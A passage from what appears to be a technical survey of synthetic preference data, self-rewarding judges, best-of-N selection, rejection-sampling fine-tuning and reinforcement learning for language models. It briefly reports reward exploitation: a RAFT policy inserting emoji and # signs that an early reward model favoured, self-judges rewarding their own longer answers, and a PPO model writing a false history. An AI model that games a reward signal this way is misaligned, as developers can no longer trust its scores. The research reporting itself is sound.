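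Whether such a check helps depends on the judge. Yang and colleagues had LLaMA relabel the RLCD pairs, then trained a policy on each set of labels. When a 7B model wrote and judged the pairs, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original labels 86% of the time on both harmlessness and helpfulness. With a 30B model, that fell to 55% on harmlessness and 47% on helpfulness.

RLCD's labels involve very little human judgement. The models that generated the responses had no alignment training, and people contributed only 16 pairs of phrases for harmlessness and one pair for helpfulness. The prompts, however, came from more than 40,000 of Anthropic's conversations for each task.

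### The best and worst of many samples

A team that already has a reward model can use it to label more data. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) samples 64 responses to each prompt from the policy and keeps only the best and the worst, as judged by an existing preference model. It then trains a new reward model on these pairs and the original data. If the pairs were chosen at random, many would be close in quality and many labels would be wrong.

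They also prove a bound on the labelling error. Suppose the preference model's probabilities are always within $\epsilon$ of the true ones, and that people would always choose the same response from some possible pair. The preference model gives that response a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$. With enough samples, the selected pair scores at least as high, so its label is right with probability at least $1-2\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, that probability is at least 80%.

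The assumption that the error stays below $\epsilon$ for every response is the weak point, because picking the responses with the highest and lowest scores also tends to pick ones that the preference model misjudges. Pace and colleagues saw no sign of this with up to 64 samples, but the gains were smaller when the original model was less accurate.

On Reddit summaries, the method raised a reward model's agreement with people from 70.9% to 72.5%, while labelling random pairs lowered it to 70.2%. The starting model had learned from half of a human preference dataset, so the new labels still build on human judgement. The method also worked when it started from AI labels, in which case the human input is whatever went into the AI judge.

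### Models that judge their own responses

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model as both policy and judge. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human demonstrations and 1,630 examples of judging. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored them out of five. They trained it on pairs of its highest- and lowest-scoring responses using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Adding only the best responses as demonstrations did not help in their experiments.

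The model's accuracy as a judge, measured against held-out human rankings, rose from 65.1% to 78.7% after it learned from the judging examples, then to 80.4% and 81.7% after two rounds of training on its own labels. Most of the improvement came before any self-training. That early improvement relied on human rankings, because Yuan and colleagues kept a judging example only if its scores agreed with them. The new prompts came from Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had aligned using more than a million human annotations.

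The average length of the model's responses also grew from 1,092 to 2,552 over the same two rounds. Yuan and colleagues note that this may have influenced GPT-4's preference for the later versions. A model that gives higher scores to long answers when judging will also reward its own long answers during training.

The judge worked from a rubric, a written list of criteria with points attached. It gave one point for relevance, another for covering much of the question, and so on up to five. The same model's accuracy was 65.1% with this prompt and 26.6% with one that described the five-point scale as a choice between levels of quality. Lambert describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers a program cannot check. They require fewer human labels, but whoever writes the criteria strongly influences the reward.

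### ALMA: 9,000 labelled examples

In *ALMA*, Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024) tried to make a pretrained model perform nearly as well as a commercial assistant, using very little labelled data. They started with Llama 3 8B, 5,000 demonstrations and 4,000 human ratings. For the ratings, Llama models wrote two responses to each of 2,000 prompts, and annotators scored every response from 0 (unusable) to 10 (outstanding).

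The ratings taught Llama 3 to act as a judge, but whole-number scores produced too many ties. The team therefore used the probability that the judge gave to each possible score:

$$s(x,y) = \sum_{k=0}^{10} k\,P(k \mid x,y)$$

If the judge gives a 70% probability to 9 and 30% to 8, the score is 8.7. If it gives 90% to 9 and 10% to 10, the score is 9.1, although 9 is the most likely whole number in both cases. The judge then scored 20,000 new responses and trained on its own scores, which is called self-distillation. The table gives its percentage accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

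| Judge | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with three examples in the prompt | 49.2 | 60.1 | 37.2 | 62.7 | 44.7 |
| Trained on the 4,000 ratings | 66.9 | 77.7 | 35.7 | 71.9 | 70.3 |
| With probability-weighted scores | 84.6 | 93.3 | 55.0 | 87.0 | 88.9 |
| With self-distillation | 86.3 | 92.2 | 53.7 | 87.0 | 92.4 |

Weighting the scores helped about as much as the human ratings and needed no new data. Self-distillation improved only the reasoning results and slightly lowered both chat results. Even the final judge was barely better than chance on hard chat comparisons.

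The rest of ALMA resembles ALMoST's second step on a much larger scale. Llama 3 wrote 100 million prompts by imitating the seed prompts, and the team grouped them into a million clusters so that each round could draw on a wide range. In each round, the team sampled 200 responses to each of 50,000 prompts, and the judge picked the best response to each prompt as a demonstration for supervised fine-tuning. In the first round, the responses came from two versions of the model trained only on the seed demonstrations. Later rounds also used responses from the latest version. Using the latest version alone led to more made-up facts. ALMA used ten such rounds and no reinforcement learning stage, and the whole process took about five days on 512 Nvidia H100 chips.

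GPT-4o gave the final model an average of 8.22 out of 10 on five sets of prompts. Meta's own Llama 3 8B Instruct, trained with millions of human annotations, scored 8.25. The pretrained model had scored 4.00, and training on the 5,000 seed demonstrations alone raised this to 7.94, which closed about 93% of the gap to Meta's model. The synthetic data closed most of the rest. The result is therefore evidence for the value of a few thousand good demonstrations as much as for the value of the judge.

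Yasunaga and colleagues say that ALMA does not distil from any other model. They took the demonstrations from Daring-Anteater, an open dataset, so their claim is true only if no aligned model wrote those responses. They also did not test safety in depth.

### Fully self-synthetic alignment

Later work removed even the seed examples. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents Self-Alignment Optimization (SAO), in which the model plays a character from a large collection of personas and writes a question that character might ask. It then writes two responses, chooses the better one and trains on the comparison, again without a separate reward model. SAO added no human feedback, but it started from Gemma-2-9B-it and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Google and Meta had already aligned using human feedback.

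On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, Gemma's win rate rose from 38.1% to 66.0%. Its length-corrected win rate rose from 51.1% to 69.2%.

Yin and colleagues also varied which model wrote the responses and which judged them. Gemma improved almost as much when it judged Llama's responses as when it judged its own. When Llama judged, Gemma's win rate fell below its starting point, whichever model wrote the responses. The judge therefore mattered far more than the writer. A model's ability to judge comes partly from its earlier alignment training.

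The paper also reports a higher win rate with Gemma's own labels (74.0%) than with GPT-4o-mini's (68.5%). After correcting for length, GPT-4o-mini's labels were slightly ahead, at 71.5% against 70.3%. Always choosing the shorter response gave a win rate of 3.3%. As with ALMoST, nobody tested always choosing the longer response.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler case, in which the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it. If one response is twice as probable as another, successful training makes the ratio larger. This can make good behaviour more reliable if the model already favours it, but it will also reinforce mistakes the model already favours.

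Self-judging has helped less with mathematics. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) therefore has the model judge its reasoning one step at a time. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) trains the judge more heavily, using supervised fine-tuning to teach it the form of a judgement and DPO to make its judgements more accurate. The judge then supplies rewards for other models.

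A judge of this kind can also score responses directly during reinforcement learning, without a reward model. Lee and colleagues tried this on summarization with the smallest PaLM 2, using a weighted score like ALMA's. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those produced by training with a reward model based on the same judge's labels. One likely reason is that a reward model learns from the policy's early responses and becomes less reliable as the policy changes.

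### What accuracy on human comparisons measures

Most of these papers test a reward model as ALMoST did, by its agreement with human choices. The test is easy to run and can catch serious failures. When Yang and colleagues trained reward models on labels from a LLaMA judge, the 7B version agreed with people on only 35.6% of harmlessness comparisons. Over 2,000 comparisons, that is too far below 50% to be chance. The model had learned a real difference between the responses, but it usually gave the higher score to the one people had rejected.

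Accuracy measures only which of two responses a reward model scores higher, while reinforcement learning also depends on the gap between the scores. On helpfulness, the reward models trained with Yang and colleagues' 30B judge and with RLCD had almost the same accuracy, 66.2% and 66.7%, but the average probability they gave to the response people preferred was 0.551 and 0.628 respectively. With the same KL penalty, these two reward models could train quite different policies.

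The comparisons in a test set also usually involve responses from other models, while the reward model has to choose among the policy's own responses. In one of Pace and colleagues' experiments, each new training pair consisted of the best of 64 responses and a random one. The reward model's accuracy on human comparisons fell from 70.9% to 69.5%. But when it picked the best of 64 new responses, its choice beat an ordinary response from the supervised model 87.0% of the time, up from 85.2%, as judged by a separate model trained on human preferences. The second test is closer to the task of choosing demonstrations.

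## Choosing demonstrations by reward score

A developer who has a reward model can use it to pick demonstrations from whatever a language model writes. Lambert calls this one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference training, with no standard implementation. Most versions follow the same six steps:

1. Draw a set of prompts. The simplest choice is to reuse the prompts from an earlier round of supervised fine-tuning, although this can cause some overfitting.
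2. Sample N responses to each prompt from a generator, which may be the model in training or a different one.
3. Score every response with the reward model.
4. Keep the highest-scoring responses, either for each prompt or across all prompts.
5. Remove duplicates, for example by allowing only one response per prompt.
6. Fine-tune the model on what remains, with the same loss as for human demonstrations.

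Fine-tuning on model-written text can help even if choosing responses by reward score does nothing. Lambert therefore suggests training a second model on responses picked at random from the same samples. If the model trained on the chosen responses does no better, either the reward model or the samples gave no useful signal. ALMoST used self-play without a reward model as this kind of control.

Many papers call this method rejection sampling, after a technique in statistics. The statistical technique draws samples from a distribution that is easy to sample and accepts each with a calculated probability, so that the accepted samples follow a different, harder distribution. Keeping the highest-scoring response skips that calculation. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that keeping the top k of N responses is a special case of true rejection sampling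 that does not constrain the selection to stay close to the fine-tuned model, and argues that this makes the method vulnerable to the reward model's errors.

### The best-of-N distribution

Suppose a generator gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, and let $F(y)$ be the share of its responses that score lower than $y$. For $y$ to be the best of N samples, one sample must be $y$ and the other $N-1$ must all score lower, which happens with probability $F(y)^{N-1}$. Any of the N samples could be the one that is $y$, so

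$$\pi_N(y \mid x) = N\,F(y)^{N-1}\,\pi(y \mid x)$$

With N = 4, selection multiplies each response's probability by $4F^3$. The top-scoring response becomes four times as probable, a response in the middle becomes half as probable, and the lowest-scoring ones are almost never chosen. A response at the 63rd percentile keeps the same probability.

The KL divergence from the generator is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the selected responses. For a selected response, $F$ behaves like the largest of N numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and the average of $\ln F$ is then $-1/N$. This gives

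$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln F] = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which is 0.64 nats for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16, 2.43 for N = 30 and 5.93 for N = 1,024. The reward model's accuracy does not appear in the formula. If a reward model assigned every response an arbitrary fixed score, selection would move the distribution just as far, but with no gain in quality.

Both formulas ignore the chance of sampling the same response twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the second is an upper bound, though many papers have treated it as exact. The bound is close to the true value when repeats are unlikely, as they are for responses of more than a few words. For a question with two equally likely answers, such as yes and no, the true divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats, even at N = 1,024.

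Beirami and colleagues also show that a selected response outscores a new one from the generator at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time, which is 80% for N = 4 and 97% for N = 30. These percentages are based on the reward model's own scores, so they measure how strongly selection favors high-scoring responses rather than how much it helps.

Selection also removes variety. With N = 4, one in 16 selected responses comes from the lower-scoring half of the generator's responses, because this happens only when all four samples come from that half. With N = 16, the share is one in 65,536. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives similar bounds for other measures of distance, including the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which is large when the new distribution almost never produces responses that the old one often did. The bound for this divergence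 is $N - 1 - \ln N$, or 1.6 nats for N = 4 and 12.2 for N = 16.

### What a moderately accurate reward model can gain

If the scores and true quality of a generator's responses to a prompt are jointly normal with correlation $c$, a response that scores $s$ standard deviations above average has an expected true quality $c \cdot s$ standard deviations above average. The best-scoring of N responses has an expected score $m_N$ standard deviations above average, where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of N standard normal variables, so the expected gain in true quality is $c \cdot m_N$ standard deviations. For N = 4, $m_N$ is 1.03.

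The correlation can be worked out from the reward model's accuracy on comparisons. For two random responses, the difference in score and the difference in quality also have correlation $c$, and the probability that they have the same sign is

$$a = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(c)}{\pi}$$

Kim and colleagues found that ALMoST's synthetic reward model was 65.2% accurate, which gives $c \approx 0.46$ and a gain of 0.47 standard deviations for N = 4. The reward model trained on the full set of human labels was 71.8% accurate, which gives $c \approx 0.63$ and a gain of 0.65. A perfect reward model would give a gain of 1.03.

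| N | KL divergence (nats) | Expected maximum | Gain at 65.2% accuracy | Gain at 71.8% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 0.81 | 1.12 |
| 30 | 2.43 | 2.04 | 0.94 | 1.29 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 3.25 | 1.49 | 2.05 |

Under these assumptions, more samples can make up for a less accurate reward model. The synthetic reward model would reach a gain of 0.65 with eight samples instead of four. Generating four more responses per prompt probably costs far less than collecting the nearly 44,000 human labels used to train the more accurate model.

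ALMoST's ablation, in which selection raised the student's win rate over Alpaca from 40.0% to 54.3%, provides a rough check on this result. If the student kept the whole gain of 0.47 and its responses varied in quality as much as Alpaca's, the win rate should have risen to about 53%. The test was small, so the close match could easily be luck.

The calculation assumes that the human labels contain no errors. Even a perfect reward model would disagree with some labels, so the calculation underestimates the correlation. The contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If the labels here were equally noisy, with independent errors equally likely on every pair, the gains for N = 4 would be about 0.67 for the synthetic reward model and 0.87 for the human-trained one.

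The estimate is probably too high because it also assumes that the correlation found in the test holds among candidates for a demonstration. Those candidates all come from one model with one prompt, so they are likely to be more similar than the test responses, and a correlation usually falls when the range of quality narrows.

The normal distribution also implies that a high score is as informative at the extremes as near the average, so the gain keeps growing with N. Real reward models tend to make their worst errors on unusual responses, and true quality can fall when N is large enough. The table's bottom row is therefore the least reliable.

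### Ranking within a prompt or across prompts

Lambert compares two ways of choosing responses with a small example. A reward model has scored four responses to each of five prompts, and the developer wants five demonstrations.

| Prompt | Scores | Best for each prompt | Top five overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
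| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | none |

Ranking across all prompts raises the average score slightly, from 0.76 to 0.78, but prompt 5 is lost and prompt 3 appears twice.

Scores for different prompts may not be comparable. The reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding 5 points to the score of every response to one prompt would leave the loss unchanged. For this reason, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) call comparisons across prompts meaningless in *RAFT* and rank responses only within each prompt. When they added random noise to the scores, including a shift shared by all responses to a prompt, their method still worked well, while PPO learned much more slowly.

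Even if the scores are comparable, applying the same standard to every prompt favours easy ones. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics, where a verifier accepts or rejects each answer. In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined MetaMathQA, a popular dataset whose developers sampled the same number of solutions to every problem and kept the correct ones. For 51.1% of the hardest problems, no sampled solution was accepted. The hardest level was the largest group in the original problem set, but it supplied only 10.5% of the accepted solutions.

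Tong and colleagues fixed this by sampling more for hard problems. In one version, they sampled solutions to each problem from a model until 40 were correct or they reached a limit. In another, the target rose with difficulty, up to 192 correct solutions for the hardest problems. Each version produced about 590,000 examples, and models trained on them did better than models trained on an ordinary filtered dataset of the same size. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar scheme with 2, 10 and then 100 attempts as problems get harder.

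Keeping the best response to every prompt avoids this bias, but if all four responses to a hard prompt are bad, the least bad one still becomes a demonstration. A verifier would reject all four, but a reward model that can only compare responses to the same prompt has no fixed standard for rejecting them.

### A rising threshold and repeated ranking

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, developed a method that filters the same samples several times. They tested it on machine translation, using a reward model trained on human judgements. ReST has two steps:

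1. In the Grow step, the current policy writes many translations of each source sentence. These join the original human translations, and the reward model scores them all.
2. In the Improve step, the policy trains only on translations that score above a threshold. The threshold then rises and the policy trains again on the smaller, better set that remains.

The thresholds rose through some or all of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first was always above the average score, so even the loosest filter removed weaker translations. Each round started from the previous round's policy and used a lower learning rate, because large models quickly overfit small datasets. After several Improve steps, a new Grow step could sample from the better policy.

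On German-to-English translation, the supervised policy averaged 70.9 out of 100. Training on its own samples without a filter raised the score to 71.9, while four Improve steps, which filtered the same samples by reward, raised it to 77.8. Most of this gain therefore came from selection. A second Grow step raised the score to 83.1.

Human raters also preferred every version of ReST to the supervised policy, but they ranked the versions differently from the reward model and rated a single Grow step best. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that the reward model became less reliable as the policy moved away from the data used to train the reward model.

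ReST uses one reward threshold for all source sentences, so a sentence with no translation above the threshold contributes no training data. A single threshold is easier to justify for translation than for chat, because the reward model is meant to give translations of different sentences comparable scores. Raising the threshold has no effect with a verifier that gives only 0 or 1, since every threshold in between selects the same data, as *Beyond Human Data* (2023) points out. That paper's version of ReST starts each round of fine-tuning from the original pretrained model, which limits how far the policy drifts.

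RAFT, the method of Dong and colleagues, filters each set of samples once and then collects new ones. In each round, the policy generates K responses to each of 2,048 prompts and trains on the response to each prompt that the reward model scores highest. Because the policy has improved since the last round, the selected responses are usually better too. The rounds continue until the reward stops rising, which took between 10 and 18 rounds in their experiments.

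The main experiment started from a LLaMA-7B model already trained on human-preferred responses and used a reward model trained on human comparisons, so it tests the selection method but not synthetic labels. RAFT raised the average reward from 0.77 to 2.29, while PPO reached 2.08. On 100 prompts, people preferred RAFT's responses 66 times and PPO's 14 times, with 20 ties. Against a PPO model trained with a weaker KL penalty, RAFT led by only 44 to 32.

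In RAFT and ReST, developers can read the selected responses before the policy trains on them. An early reward model in the RAFT project gave high scores to responses with emoji and the # sign, and the policy soon inserted these symbols at random in its text. Dong and colleagues noticed that the selected data had become less diverse, and cleaned or deleted the affected responses.

*ReST-RL* (2025) uses selected responses as starting points instead of demonstrations. It keeps only the opening of a high-scoring solution, has the policy write new endings, and then improves those endings by reinforcement learning.

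### Temperature, sample size and prompts

The generator's temperature controls how varied its responses are. At a low temperature, the generator nearly always samples its most probable tokens, so the N responses are similar and choosing the one with the highest reward score gains little. Raising the temperature makes the responses differ more but makes the average response worse.

Dong and colleagues measured how sampling temperature affects reward and variety of wording. The best of K = 8 responses from the starting model had an average reward of 3.41 at a temperature of 0.7 and 2.48 at 1.0. After RAFT training, the rewards were almost the same, at 2.20 and 2.14, and the model trained at the higher temperature used more varied wording. The researchers recommend the highest temperature at which the text still reads normally, with a larger K to make up for the lower quality. At still higher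 temperatures, their model could produce random symbols.

Increasing K has diminishing returns. Dong and colleagues show that the average reward of the best of K responses can rise no faster than the square root of $\ln K$. At a temperature of 0.85, the final reward was 2.18 with K = 8, 2.25 with K = 16 and 2.33 with K = 32. People preferred the model trained with K = 32 to the one with K = 8 on 40 of 100 prompts and the reverse on 24, with 36 ties, which is a modest benefit. Training with K = 32 took about seven hours instead of five, because sampling and scoring more responses takes longer. The difference would have been larger, but K = 32 needed fewer rounds.

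ReST's results also suggest that improving the generator is better than continuing to sample from a weak one. The best ReST policy needed fewer than 10 samples to match the reward that the supervised policy reached with 200.

Increasing N cannot make up for kinds of prompt that are missing from the set. Simulated dialogue is one way to add prompts, since each follow-up question from the simulated user is a new prompt with its own context. The KL divergences of the turns add up, so two turns of ALMoST's best-of-4 selection move a conversation up to 1.27 nats from what the generator would have written without selection.

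Choosing responses turn by turn can overlook their effect on the rest of the conversation. A clarifying question may score lower than a long answer, even if it would have led to a more useful conversation. Kim and colleagues limited conversations to two turns and focused on single questions. Their reward model was also trained only on single queries, so its scores for later turns were less certain.

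### What the generator never writes

Selecting the best of N responses multiplies the probability of any given response by at most N. If a generator answers a question correctly once in 100 attempts, best-of-4 selection with a perfect reward model raises that to about 4 in 100. Selection can't produce a correct answer that the generator never gives.

Repeated sampling can still find rare correct answers if each attempt takes little compute and checking is reliable. A generator that is right 1% of the time has a 63% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 100 attempts. Tong and colleagues found that DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a small model trained for mathematics, could solve about 90% of 500 competition problems when it had more than 100 attempts at each, and over 99% with enough attempts. Checking the final answer was enough to find the successes, although this check can also accept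 a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

With a learned reward model, rare answers are also the hardest ones to judge. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit that applies to every method that samples from a generator and scores the results. Let $\pi^*$ be a policy that gives good responses. Its coverage coefficient is

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

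which is large when the generator $\pi$ rarely writes what $\pi^*$ would. If $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the generator's responses, there are cases in which any such method falls short of $\pi^*$ by at least $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, however many samples it draws.

For example, suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and the one excellent response makes up 1% of the generator's output, so that C = 100. A reward model that was completely wrong about that response and right about everything else would have a root-mean-square error of only 0.1. The bound then gives a shortfall of at least 0.25. This is a worst case, and a typical reward model may do much better. But a low average error, like high accuracy on ordinary comparisons, is weak evidence that a reward model can judge the rare responses that would improve the demonstrations most.

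A better generator can therefore help even when better selection would not. Dong and colleagues trained GPT-Neo-2.7B, an older and weaker model, on its own selected responses, and its average reward rose from −1.23 to 0.21. When they trained it on responses selected from LLaMA-7B instead, the average reached 0.74. Changing a generator's prompt can have a similar effect, because it makes some responses more common before selection. In ALMoST's ablation, the better prompt helped more than selection by the reward model.

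## What fine-tuning keeps of the selection and what reinforcement learning adds

A developer with a generator and a reward model can sample N responses to each question and show the user only the one with the highest score. This gives the full benefit of selection without further training, but every answer takes N times as much computation to produce. Fine-tuning on selected responses moves that computation into training, so the model needs only one attempt per question. In most experiments the fine-tuned model performs worse than selection, and reinforcement learning with the same reward model or verifier often does better.

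### A comparison with human judges

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared these options in *AlpacaFarm*. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 10,000 demonstrations, had it write pairs of responses to 10,000 more instructions, and paid crowdworkers about $3,000 to pick the better response in each pair. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it for best-of-N selection when answering, for PPO, and for one round of fine-tuning on best-of-N responses, which they call expert iteration. Expert iteration and PPO used the same 20,000 new instructions. Crowdworkers then compared each model's responses to 805 test instructions with those of Davinci-003.

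| Model | Human win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B before fine-tuning | 6.5% | 950 |
| Supervised, 10,000 demonstrations | 44.3% | 278 |
| Supervised, 52,000 demonstrations | 40.7% | 383 |
| Further fine-tuning on the preferred response in each human comparison | 37.9% | 371 |
| Fine-tuning on best-of-N responses | 45.7% | 458 (N = 16) |
| Best-of-16 selection | 51% | 565 |
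| Best-of-1,024 selection | 50.7% | |
| PPO | 55.1% | 624 to 683 |

Best-of-1,024 selection raised the win rate 6.4 points above the supervised model's, but fine-tuning on selected responses kept only 1.4 of those points. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the 1.4-point gain in the human results is not distinguishable from zero. When prompted language models replaced the crowdworkers throughout, fine-tuning kept 5.2 of 8.3 points. Fine-tuning lost part of the gain in both versions, but how much is uncertain. The choice of N doesn't explain the loss, since fine-tuning worked best with N = 16 and best-of-16 selection was about as good as best-of-1,024.

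PPO did better than selection. It also took less time, reaching its best results in under two hours on a machine with eight Nvidia A100 chips, while sampling the best-of-16 responses for fine-tuning took about four hours.

Best-of-16 selection made responses 287 characters longer on average. The model fine-tuned on them kept 63% of that increase, but only about a fifth of the increase in human win rate. The crowdworkers preferred the longer response 62% of the time and the one with a list 69% of the time, so some of PPO's lead may also come from length. Dubois and colleagues could not tell whether their models had become more accurate. When asked who made Berlin, the supervised model credited the German people in one sentence, while the PPO model wrote a full history that wrongly described Otto von Bismarck as the city's mayor.

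All of these models started from model-written demonstrations, because the 10,000 came from Alpaca's dataset. The experiment therefore compares ways of using a reward model after training on synthetic demonstrations, and has no condition with human demonstrations. The reward model, however, learned from human choices.

A smaller test used AI labels in place of the human choices. PPO with a reward model trained on GPT-4's choices won 50% of comparisons judged by humans, against 55% with human labels and 44% for the supervised model. GPT-4's labels therefore produced a little over half of the gain that human labels did. Dubois and colleagues also collected labels from 13 simulated annotators and flipped a quarter of them at random to imitate human inconsistency. PPO with these noisier labels won only 43%. The consistent labels trained a better assistant, although the noisy ones showed more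 realistically how training on human labels behaves.

### Why imitation loses part of the gain

With unlimited selected responses and a flexible enough model, supervised fine-tuning would reproduce the best-of-N distribution exactly. Real training sets are finite, often with one response per prompt. Best-of-4 selection shifts the generator's distribution by at most 0.64 nats over a whole response, while specifying the exact wording of a 200-token response can take more than 100 nats. A single demonstration therefore teaches mostly incidental wording and very little about why the response was selected. Training a model on its own unselected samples produces no change on average, so any improvement must come from the small shift from selection.

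Supervised fine-tuning also does not use the lower-scoring responses. If four responses to a prompt score 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, it trains the model only on the first. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), a simple reinforcement learning method, weights each response by its score minus the average score of the other three. Training makes responses with positive weights more probable and those with negative weights less probable.

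| Score | Weight in fine-tuning on the best of four | Weight in RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | +0.43 |
| 0.7 | 0 | +0.17 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0 | −0.37 |

RLOO trains the policy toward responses that score above the average of the others sampled for the same prompt and away from those that score below it, in proportion to the difference. The policy generates new samples after each update, so it learns from mistakes it still makes, whereas a fixed set of demonstrations stays the same as the model changes.

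One result from AlpacaFarm hints that the losing responses matter even without fresh samples. DPO, which trains on both the winners and losers in a fixed set of comparisons, tied with PPO at 46.8% with simulated judges. Fine-tuning on only the winners gave 36.6%, no better than the supervised model. AlpacaFarm did not test DPO with human judges.

### Distilling best-of-N more closely

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, treat the problem as one of matching two distributions. Supervised fine-tuning on selected responses minimises the KL divergence

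$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_N}\left[\log \frac{\pi_N(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi_N$ is the best-of-N distribution and $\pi$ the policy. The average runs over selected responses, so the policy pays heavily for missing something that selection would choose. It pays much less for continuing to write things that selection would reject. The divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_N)$, averages over the policy's own responses and penalises exactly those mistakes.

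Minimising this second divergence is a form of reinforcement learning. The policy that maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. If the reward is $r = \log F(y)$, where $F(y)$ is the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower than $y$, and $\beta = 1/(N-1)$, this becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,F(y)^{N-1}$, which is the best-of-N distribution up to a constant factor. For N = 4, $\beta$ is one third.

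The logarithm penalizes bad responses heavily. A response better than nearly all the others gets a reward close to 0, one in the middle gets −0.69, and one at the 10th percentile gets −2.30. Avoiding poor responses therefore raises the reward more than turning good ones into excellent ones. Only the ranking affects the reward, so the reward doesn't change if the reward model exaggerates some gaps between scores.

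Sessa and colleagues give equal weight to both divergences. On a summarisation task with N = 8, this mixture brought the policy close to the best-of-8 distribution by both measures. Supervised fine-tuning alone produced lower-ranked responses. Sessa and colleagues also avoid large values of N by repeating selection with a small N. Best-of-2 selection from a best-of-2 distribution equals best-of-4 from the original, so ten perfect rounds would equal best-of-1,024.

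A simplified version samples one response from the policy and two from a slowly updated copy of it, then applies a fixed penalty to the policy's response if it scores below both of the others. On Gemma 7B, this version earned more reward at a given KL divergence than ordinary reinforcement learning did at any of four KL penalty strengths. Google used it to train the Gemma 1.1 models. These comparisons mostly rely on the reward model's own scores, so they are stronger evidence that the method imitates selection well than that it produces better responses.

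### The same prompts and the same verifier

The two training methods are easier to compare in experiments with a verifier, because the verifier has no errors to exploit. In *Is It RL or Data?* (2026), Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a synthetic counting task. In a typical problem, the model has to filter a range of integers, transform those that remain and give a single number as its answer, which a program compares with the correct one.

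Rejection-sampling fine-tuning drew 192 answers to each prompt from the base model and trained on the correct ones. The reinforcement learning method it was compared with, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), sampled eight answers at a time. GRPO weights each answer by how far its reward is above or below the group's average, divided by the spread of rewards in the group. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, the group has no effect on the policy.

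| Training prompts | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| The 73 mixed prompts that the base model solved in one to seven of eight attempts | 66.9% | 77.8% |

The base model scored 67.3% on the same test, so fine-tuning on its own correct answers barely changed its accuracy. These scores were measured with the model always choosing the most probable token. With random sampling, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%. But GRPO with a reward only for stating a final answer, right or wrong, raised it to 60.3%. Much of what the model learned from fine-tuning may therefore have been to finish the solution and state an answer.

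On the 73 selected prompts, GRPO also had more samples to learn from than fine-tuning did, 19,200 against 14,016. The extra samples don't explain its advantage, because it still led by 8.4 and 9.2 points in the other two comparisons, where both methods had the same number. Chaudhry also tried nine combinations of settings for fine-tuning on each set of prompts, and only one for GRPO.

Most of GRPO's improvement came on hard problems. The base model solved 29% of them, the fine-tuned models between 23% and 30%, and the GRPO models between 41% and 58%. Fine-tuning had few hard examples to learn from, a bias Tong and colleagues also found in MetaMathQA. In the mixed set, 34 of the 100 prompts were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 demonstrations. Limiting the number of answers per prompt might have narrowed the gap. GRPO did some of this rebalancing automatically, since prompts stopped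 affecting the policy once it solved them every time.

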